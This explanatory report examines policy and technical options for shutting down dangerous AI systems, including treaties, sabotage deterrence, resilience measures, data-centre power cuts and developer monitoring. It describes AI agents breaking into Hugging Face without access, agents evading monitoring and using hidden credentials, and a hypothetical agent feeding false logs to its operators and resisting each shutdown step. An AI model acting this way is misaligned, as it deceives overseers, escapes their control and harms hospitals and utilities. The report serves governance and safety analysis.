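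None of California's recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Kuang describes the September order as a revival of parts of the bill Newsom vetoed. Inspections will take longer, because the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for the organizations that would verify the switches.

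### China's emergency planning

The national emergency plan that China's government published in February 2025 includes AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. That April, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that the country needed systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning and responding to emergencies. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 names loss of control as a risk. China's cybersecurity law also allows the State Council, the national cabinet, to approve temporary limits on communications in a whole region during a serious threat to public security, which is a broader power over networks than any of the American proposals would create. Chinese officials could therefore probably order a shutdown sooner than American ones. A Chinese company would have much less chance than an American one of overturning a mistaken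 order, because Chinese courts do not act independently of the party. If an emergency began in China and spread abroad, other countries would depend on Chinese officials to recognize the danger and warn them.

### A worldwide ability to halt AI development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider all these national powers inadequate. They expect an AI system far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Such a system would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so there might be no earlier incident to trigger an order. If one government did stop a dangerous project, a company in another country could continue its own. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), therefore want countries to build an "off switch",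 the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

Scher and other MIRI researchers proposed a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The imaginary model with 100 billion weights took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five years to reach the training limit, so nobody could exceed it quickly with a cluster small enough to be exempt. People could keep using existing AI applications.

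One objection is that governments will not agree to a shutdown power, because it would require rival states to open their data centers to inspection and give up a technology that each wants for its army and economy. Proponents concede that the political will does not exist, but they reply that a frightening event could make an agreement possible, and that governments would then need plans and equipment that take years to prepare. Chips are also fairly easy to control at the source, since a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them. That advantage shrinks as more chips reach the market, which is a reason to start tracking them early even if no treaty follows.

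A fixed limit would also weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would now take about 180 times as much computing power to train. The draft therefore also bans some research into better training methods, though inspectors would find a small research group much harder to detect than a large data center.

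The treaty is meant to prevent extinction and would do less about a collapse that people survive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from models that already existed, so a ban on training larger models would not have stopped them. The register of chips would still be useful in that kind of emergency, because officials would know which data centers could be running a dangerous system and whom to call.

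### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments cannot agree to stop building advanced AI, they might still deter one another from building it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, and that each state, knowing this, would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

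The threats would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project and might then quietly corrupt a training run through an insider or a hack. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb them.

Some simple mathematics shows how reliable the threat has to be. Let *G* be what a state would gain by winning the race, *C* what it would lose if rivals wrecked its project, and *p* the chance that they would wreck it in time. Racing pays on average if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*, so the threat deters only if

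*p* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

In nuclear deterrence, *C* is enormous because the attacker would lose its cities, so even a modest chance of retaliation can be enough. Losing some data centers is a much smaller loss relative to the prize. If *G* is ten times *C*, the state must expect sabotage to succeed more than 91 percent of the time to be deterred. But a rival can try more than once. If each attempt independently has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is about 94 percent, provided the race lasts long enough for all four.

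Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that states cannot see one another's projects clearly and have not agreed on a line that projects must not cross. They also cannot be sure that an attack would do more than delay a project. A government that misread a nuclear-armed rival could then bomb its data centers over an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that states often deter one another without an exact line, and that spies can learn much about projects that employ many people and need huge sites. They added that the alternatives also have serious problems. Their reply works better for slow projects than for fast ones. If an AI began improving itself within weeks, a government might have time for one attempt instead of several, and a large, open attack would be the most reliable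 option.

Sabotage would also not help with an accident in a country's own hospitals or power grid. For that, the government needs a legal power over its own companies. An attack on a data center's electricity could even cut off the town next to it, causing the kind of failure that a shutdown power is supposed to prevent. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building large data centers far from cities.

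## The case for resilience over emergency shutdown

A shutdown order can stop an AI system that is doing harm, but it can't restore power or water supplies that have already failed. Some researchers therefore want governments to put most of their effort into resilience.

### Why resilience might come first

Resilience helps whatever caused the disruption. A hospital with generator fuel, stored water and paper charts can treat patients through a blackout whether a storm, a hostile state, a runaway AI agent or a faulty update cut the power. This matters because officials may not know the cause for days. Jackson (2026) notes in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that most resilience measures work without anyone establishing who or what is responsible.

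People can also support resilience without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A mayor who thinks talk of rogue AI is nonsense may still want backup pumps for the waterworks in case of floods and storms. But some measures, such as paying staff to stay in practice at work that AI now does, are worthwhile only if AI is reasonably likely to fail, and people disagree about that.

Another advantage of resilience is that it consists of thousands of smaller decisions that people make in ordinary times, and a few bad ones don't ruin the rest. An official with a shutdown power may have only a few hours to make a single decision, and could wreck services for nothing or act too late. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that lawmakers have left it unclear who would decide, what they would switch off and when they would be justified.

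But decisions without a deadline are easy to put off or reverse. In 2006 California began buying mobile hospitals and 2,400 ventilators for a future pandemic. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011, which saved less than $6 million a year, and had given up the stock long before COVID-19 arrived.

### AI as a normal technology

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization based on a similar view. They call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's abilities.

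They sort other views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether people take these bottlenecks seriously. Many AI executives consider only the potential and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's harshest critics expect the same and conclude that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe. Others see the bottlenecks but want to keep professions and institutions as they are. The "missing quadrant" is taking both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, if AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, the three researchers want to know how to speed up trials without making them less safe.

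They argue for resilience because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, nobody can rely on every model being well behaved or on keeping the dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They want many kinds of defense and call resilience the most neglected.

That last claim is harder to judge than it was a year ago. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion to help society withstand the effects of AI. But pledged money may not be spent, and a small water company could remain neglected even while AI researchers receive a great deal.

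Narayanan and Kapoor made the fuller argument in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and deciding to use them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

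"AI as Normal Technology" warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. One reason is that attempts to restrict advanced AI to a few companies would leave more hospitals and banks relying on the same models. A single flaw could then expose all of them, much as shared flaws let worms spread through Windows computers in the early 2000s.

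Census Bureau figures are some evidence for slow adoption. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, only a quarter of US business establishments use AI. But AI agents can attack a business that hasn't adopted AI, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being given access.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which also gives some cause for worry. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Breaking into a server is checkable, because the agent knows at once whether it got in. AI could therefore become very good at attacking infrastructure while society is still slow to put AI to use. That would make resilience more urgent but weaken the argument that drastic powers are unnecessary.

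### Jackson's argument from competition

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, however good its safety devices, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a regular part of life, because companies are adding them to already complicated systems and the agents act faster than people can respond.

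He concludes that countries should compete for the largest benefit after accident losses, rather than to be first. In his example, a country that gets advanced AI late but loses 5 percent less to accidents can overtake the leader. Suppose each country gains $100 billion a year from AI, and the leader has a five-year head start but loses $90 billion a year to accidents. The leader keeps $10 billion a year, so it is $50 billion ahead when the second country begins. The second country loses $85.5 billion a year, keeps $14.5 billion and catches up in about 11 years. If accidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, catching up would take 900 years.

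The argument is therefore strong only if losses from accidents equal most of what AI produces. Jackson accepts that accidents have done fairly little damage so far. However, his practical proposals don't depend on the race, and many would cost little.

| Who acts | What they do | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Keep some money in an account that no AI agent can use | An agent empties or locks the main account |
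| Companies | Cap the number of orders an agent can place in an hour | An agent orders thousands of parts instead of one |
| Infrastructure operators | Learn to tell agents' traffic from other traffic and block it if necessary | Agents overload a network that everyone needs |
| Data centers | Track which customer's system is doing what, so that staff can stop only one | Stopping a harmful system cuts off every other customer |
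| State and local governments | Practice for AI incidents and prepare ways to communicate without AI | Emergency crews lose contact with one another |
| National governments | Write liability and insurance rules that reward careful companies | Companies leave other people to pay for their failures |

He also suggests a public hotline for reporting AI misbehavior, modeled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. He acknowledges that the campaign produced many useless reports but thinks AI could now help sort them.

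Jackson wants companies to build kill switches for individual AI agents, and he points out that ending a blackout may require shutting down whatever AI system is destabilizing the grid. He warns that emergency crews and local companies may not be able to work out what to shut down in time unless they have prepared. He mainly wants the switches to be narrow enough that using one doesn't create a second emergency.

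### Four measures and the failures they limit

Manual operation limits the damage when control software fails or nobody can trust it. To run this way, a power company needs switches people can work by hand, paper diagrams, radios, and enough staff who have practiced. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within hours in 2015. Jackson warns that failures will be extremely hard to fix if engineers redesign a system so it cannot run without AI.

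Keeping the staff costs money every year, and the benefit may never come. Suppose 40 engineers cost a company $6 million a year and could shorten a bad outage from five days to one. If each day without power costs the region $100 million, they would save the region $400 million, so they are worth employing if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 1.5 percent. But if the company bears only a tenth of the loss, it saves $40 million and will want to keep them only if the chance is above 15 percent. Resilience therefore often needs a regulator who can make companies pay for it, even though it may not need agreement about AI.

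Using separate suppliers and models limits failures that strike many places at once. If ten hospitals all rely on one AI model that has a 1 percent chance of failing badly each year, a failure affects all ten together. If five of them switch to a second, equally reliable model that fails independently, the chance that at least one group has trouble in a given year roughly doubles, to 2 percent, but the chance that all ten do drops to 1 in 10,000. The average number of hospitals affected each year stays the same, but when only one group is affected, the five working hospitals can usually take the others' emergency patients. Much of this benefit is lost if both models run in the same data center or contain the same flaw.

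Offline backups limit the loss of data. An intruder who has an administrator's password can delete every copy on the network, but not one on a disconnected disk. Maersk recovered in 2017 only because a power cut had happened to protect one copy. The backups must also go back to before the damage began. If a faulty agent has been altering patients' records for six weeks and the hospital keeps copies for 30 days, every copy contains altered records. Staff also need to practice restoring the data, since an untested backup may not work.

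Public stocks and drills limit the harm from failures that outlast ordinary supplies. Finland has kept reserves of grain, fuel and medicine since the Cold War, and Sweden tells households to be ready to manage on their own for a week. Such supplies let crews concentrate on repairs instead of delivering food. Drills reveal problems that look harmless in written plans. A town might discover that its hospital, police and waterworks all expect the same company to deliver their emergency fuel.

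These measures become harder to adopt as AI spreads. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, creating security problems they have struggled with ever since. The paper urges operators to act now, because changing course will cost far more once AI is built into essential services and fewer people are left who can step in. AI also depends on the services it helps to run. A data center needs electricity and water, so an AI system that helps manage the grid could lose its own power in a blackout, just when the operators need it.

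### Britain's choice in the autumn of 2026

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for a legal power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. They described it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that regulators had no flexible way to disconnect an out-of-control system. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, later supported a similar proposal in the House of Commons, according to hronika.info's Russian-language report *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026).

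The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Parliament could still pass such a law, but probably won't without the government's support.

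The government's reason is good when an attack comes from abroad, but weaker when the trouble is inside the country. If an agent were disrupting a British hospital, cutting off British access to the model it runs on might well stop the agent, even if the same model kept running in California.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought a British switch would give people little protection, because they would still be at the mercy of superintelligent systems built in the United States. If he is right about the danger, Britain needs other countries to be able to stop their own systems, so his objection doesn't support relying on resilience.

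Kelly (2026) reports another criticism in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. Anthropic's response to the American export controls of June 2026 showed why, as it cut off all users of two models. If the American government gains a shutdown power, a British company could lose its AI system through an order that Britain has no say in. Resilience would protect the company against other countries' emergency measures as well as against AI.

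The government announced its own plans in October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The minister promised to use frontier AI to strengthen the government's cyber defenses and to set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament.

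A week later, on October 19, the government proposed an amendment to that bill. The amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will come in secondary legislation, after ministers have consulted the industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as a much larger step. She writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data center used its model.

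Smith fears that such rules will delay British access to new models, including those that find security flaws. She cites research showing that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Those delays happened before the amendment existed, so they don't show what it would do. Her stronger complaint is that Parliament had roughly one day to examine such broad powers.

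The bill had still not become law at the end of November. It would tighten security rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centers and outside IT providers, and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government has promised only to review whether its own services should follow the same rules. This gap is conspicuous because attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI.

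The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Most of this program is meant to prevent attackers from getting into computers. It does less to provide the engineers, spare parts and food that people would need during a long failure.

### Whether resilience is enough without a switch

Supporters of a shutdown power reply that resilience gives people time to respond but does not stop a system that keeps adapting. Repair crews can catch up once a storm passes, but an AI agent might keep attacking and learn from each repair.

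Suppose an agent disables 12 of a region's 100 substations every day and crews restore 10. The region loses two a day, so none will be working after 50 days. If extra crews raise repairs to 11 a day, the region has 100 days. If the agent then learns to disable 15 a day, it has 25. More crews and spare parts can postpone the collapse, but somebody eventually has to stop the agent or shut it out. Hugging Face showed that this can be done without a government order, though a small utility might need one.

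Jackson writes that resilience would support a country's race toward more advanced AI by hedging against the risks. Advocates of shutdown may also distrust this argument, since anyone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would see that support as a drawback.

Gruetzemacher treats shutdown and resilience as complements. He agrees that a hostile AI system would adapt to whatever people did. But he doesn't think a shutdown would be enough either, because the system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once the restrictions were lifted. Officials would have to find and remove those copies before lifting the restrictions, and society would have to manage without the affected networks or power in the meantime. A country with two weeks of food could not sustain a shutdown that had to last two months.

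He therefore gives priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power. He also suggests that strong preparations might deter a hostile AI system, because a takeover would seem less certain to succeed. This is speculative, since nobody knows how such a system would judge its chances.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could start work on resilience immediately and would meet less political resistance, whereas the harshest shutdown measures would need a system of authorization like those for national security. He argues that automatic circuit breakers could also be installed now with little political difficulty. A government could work on both while its legislature debated who may order a wider shutdown.

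## Can a running AI system be found and switched off?

Anyone who orders a shutdown has to know which machines the AI system is running on and who can turn them off. If the machines are all in one building, turning them off may be easy. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" but considers a worldwide one almost impossible.

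An agent can also act on one company's machines while the model behind it runs on another's. Hugging Face could lock the intruding agents out of its network, but only OpenAI, whose machines were running the models, could stop them from trying somewhere else.

### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 white paper from Brown University by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, describes six increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI system that has escaped human control in the United States.

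| Step | Who can act | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system and detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has passwords or accounts that no person knows about |
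| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, doesn't respond or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force companies to cut the facility's network connections | Internet carriers, exchange points and the data center's operator | Officials have to reach many companies, and missing one connection leaves the system online |
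| 6. Cut the facility's power from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

In tests, AI agents have already shown signs of getting around monitoring and have used credentials their operators did not know about.

Cutting the power matters only if the earlier steps fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the agent is using the company's accounts and monitoring against the company, or because people do not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures could all happen at once, because a capable hostile system would have reason to cause them.

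They put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most disruptive step. A server with eight chips, enough to run the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, draws about 10 kilowatts. If the server is in a 30-megawatt data center, a utility that cuts the grid connection to stop it also cuts off equipment that draws about 3,000 times as much power.

The earlier steps can be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a network company, which can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. A data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Each level also has its own owner, who may have nothing to do with the company that made the AI system, so a government that wants to use these switches has to know in advance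 whom to contact.

The right response depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the person's access may be enough. If an AI agent has escaped without its company noticing, officials may need several broader measures at once, carried out by parties who have never worked together. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive combination that would stop the incident, and to decide how to check that it worked.

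### On the developer's own servers

A developer that runs a model in its own data center can take the first four steps without asking anyone, but it may still need days to find everything. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company began responding after an alert on July 19, 2026. Staff soon began stopping the tests involved, but they did not report that they had shut down all work using that family of models until July 23. They later found another version of the model, which was handling little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. Stopping the models took the company ten days, even though it was entitled to switch off the machines they ran on.

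OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new procedure in which software monitors a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works, and pages staff if it detects something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before the change, the staff on call had let the tests continue after an alarm.

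OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. A different kind of misbehavior might be harder to detect.

At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents take about 90 actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to send the alert itself within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so the agents could take about 180 actions after detection before anyone had to stop them.

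OpenAI is therefore building tools that would automatically end a test if staff did not respond to an alert. Other tools would let staff halt every test of a certain kind across the company. OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Tests are a sensible place to start because stopping one by mistake wastes some computing time but doesn't interrupt a service that a hospital, for example, relies on.

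Anthropic has focused more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage at all, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Its monitoring can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert people. Anthropic tested it on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. If each attack went through all ten trials, the monitor caught an average of 23 to 47 percent of the attacks per trial. The attacks were designed for the test, so ordinary misbehavior may be easier to catch. But an automatic switch cannot respond to anything the monitor misses.

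A developer could also have a working switch and choose not to use it. Vermeer thinks companies have little incentive to use one, because a shutdown disrupts their business and helps their competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making such a system work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such policy, though the company can change it at any time.

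### On a customer's servers

Developers sometimes license a model to another company, which runs it on hardware it chooses. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent. The firm leases capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space for servers. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it.

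The first three steps fail:

- The agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.
- It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list to revoke.
- The developer's license covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the servers.

The data center's operator could still easily switch off the leased servers, but somebody would first have to convince the operator that a paying customer with normal-looking logs is running a dangerous system. The customer could sue an operator that acted on a mistaken warning. A court order would remove that worry, but getting one would take time.

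If the operator refused, officials could turn to the companies that connect the building to the internet. A large colocation center may have dozens of them, and the agent could stay online through any connection that officials overlooked. The utility could also cut power to the building, but this would affect the other tenants, and the backup generators would probably start within seconds.

The example works only if the firm stays deceived or refuses to help. If a hospital traced the attack to the firm and showed it convincing evidence, the firm could switch off its servers that afternoon. But the example is still plausible, because a business that sells cyber operations may get many complaints and be used to ignoring them.

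Some firms buy an off switch for the AI agents they run. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the switch can block only the credentials it has on record, and the agent in the Brown example would have had others.

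Colgan and colleagues think officials are most likely to want a power cut in a case like this one, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware, no developer can shut it down, and officials still have to follow the law. In a milder incident, the companies involved would probably deal with the problem themselves. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles, and a system that dangerous might have spread beyond any single building.

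They identify five ways a power shutdown could fail today, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institutions should act. Locating the agent is hard partly because the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. The victim of an attack may also see only the last computer in a chain. After Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, four days passed before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI.

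### Why cutting the grid connection may not stop a data center

Data centers have batteries and generators because their customers expect them to keep working through a blackout. Colgan and colleagues note that on-site backup power kept data centers running when two recent events cut their grid connection. Backup power works well in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

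Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that on July 22, 2026, a fault on a high-voltage line caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power. That is about as much electricity as three million American homes use on average. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM says the data centers disconnected themselves in reaction to the fault; nobody had ordered them to.

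Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, examined the first in its *Incident Review* and warned operators to expect more as data centers multiply. Power Magazine reports that most of the missing demand did not return for hours. Data center equipment had switched the sites to backup power after counting three voltage disturbances, and they stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand.

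These events show that many large data centers can keep running for hours after suddenly losing grid power, but not how long they could last. Data centers commonly store enough diesel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries, so officials might have to block fuel trucks as well. If police entered the site to stop the generators, they could just as easily have the staff switch off the right servers. Cutting grid power would work better against a small office with a single server and no generator, but one is harder to find.

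Disconnecting many data centers without warning can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, voltage and frequency rose suddenly because power plants were producing more electricity than customers were using. The grid operator, PJM, reduced generation and brought the imbalance within its limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. A planned shutdown could avoid most of the problem by giving the operator notice.

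The US government has already used emergency measures to move data centers off the grid while keeping them running. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, during a heat wave in early July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning. Kenney (2026), in *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*, describes the order as allowing them to do so. Either way, the measure relied on AI systems being able to keep running without the grid.

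### Who has the legal power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system today. Existing emergency laws serve other purposes. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, mainly to prevent outages. A 2015 amendment adds powers to protect the grid itself from attack. These powers might apply if an AI agent were attacking power companies, but it is much less clear that they would apply if it were attacking hospitals. State rules generally let a utility disconnect a customer over unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but not over the software the customer runs.

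The Brown team judges that the legal powers for cutting network connections are ill-suited to the task, untested or both. The Communications Act, for example, lets the president close communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. That power predates the internet, so a network company could argue in court that it does not apply.

If private companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown and the power grid is at best a weak backstop. Judges have approved comparable measures against ordinary malicious software. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop running the program. But investigators had already identified the servers and prepared the case, and doing the same against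 an unknown agent would be much harder.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. California's recommendations, which came out three weeks after the Brown paper, partly address this by requiring developers to demonstrate that their shutdown plans work. But a successful demonstration on a developer's own servers would not help with an agent running on hardware that a customer leases.

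A law could close much of this gap without touching the grid. It could require data center operators to know which customer uses which server, keep someone on call at all hours and switch off specific equipment on a judge's order. It could also protect them from lawsuits for following such an order. That would speed up the fourth step, which is enough in the middle case.

### In several countries

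An American order to an American cloud company might also stop servers that the company owns in Ireland or Singapore, if local law allows it. When a foreign company owns the servers, American officials need help from the government of that company's country. The usual legal channels between countries are far too slow for an emergency shutdown. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that foreign requests to the United States for email records took about ten months on average. Police in different countries can move faster if they have prepared together.

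An agent that depends on a closed model needs either a copy of the model weights or a connection to servers that have one. If the developer has the only copies, shutting them down stops the agent everywhere, even if its programs are spread over 50 countries. Securing model weights therefore matters for shutdown as well as for keeping models away from criminals.

If working copies exist in several countries, nearly every attempt to stop them has to succeed. Suppose copies of a system run at 20 sites, and authorities have a 95 percent chance of finding and stopping each one in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, authorities would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent at each site. Stopping 19 would still limit the damage for a while, but the remaining copy might be enough for the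 system to spread again.

In January 2021, after long preparation, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of computers infected with malicious software, and the network stopped working. Ten months later, criminals began rebuilding it. People ran Emotet, so the case is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave, but it shows that a successful international shutdown may delay a threat without ending it.

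The Brown team limits its analysis to the United States and to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They write that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

### When anyone can download the weights

A shutdown order could make the developer of an open-weight model stop running it on company servers and take down the download page, but it could not recall the copies people already have. Other websites that host the files could also remove them, which would slow new users down. A copy already causing harm would keep running until whoever controls its hardware switched it off.

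Officials can therefore stop one misbehaving copy of an open model, if they can find it, much as they would stop the agent on leased servers. They cannot stop every copy, which matters if a flaw in the model could make thousands of them misbehave in the same way. Cloud companies could look for the model on their machines and suspend it, but a business that runs it on its own server would have to hear about the flaw and choose to act.

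A switch in the hardware could avoid some of these limits, because it would work whatever model a chip was running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid license to operate. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, suggests that each data center chip should have to receive a signal from the authorities every minute to keep running. Officials could then shut chips down by withholding the signal, without having to find them first.

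Such a signal would also create a new single point of failure. If the office that sent it lost its network connection, every chip that depended on it would stop within a minute. A hacker who stole the secret keys could stop the chips deliberately, or keep them running after officials tried to stop them. Longer-lasting licenses would make accidental shutdowns less likely but emergency ones slower. Officials would also need a record of each chip's location to stop one data center rather than every one in a country.

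Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says they would have to become much harder to circumvent. Countries would also have to coordinate so that all advanced AI chips had the mechanism. Even then, older chips would keep working without it. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, seven-eighths of the computing power would be under control after three years. The remaining eighth would be as much as the whole world has today, enough to run a great many copies of today's models.

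### Measures against a system that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), considers the extreme case, in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the US government. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excludes cutting power to particular data centers, which he thinks would be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. He examined three options and found none reliable.

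The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. It is doubtful that the pulse would disable the right equipment, because ordinary building materials weaken it considerably and nobody can predict its effect without trying it. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of weapons. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

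The pulse would also have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people. Vermeer points out that a system with protected machines or good backups might recover, while people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. The attack could therefore cause societal collapse itself.

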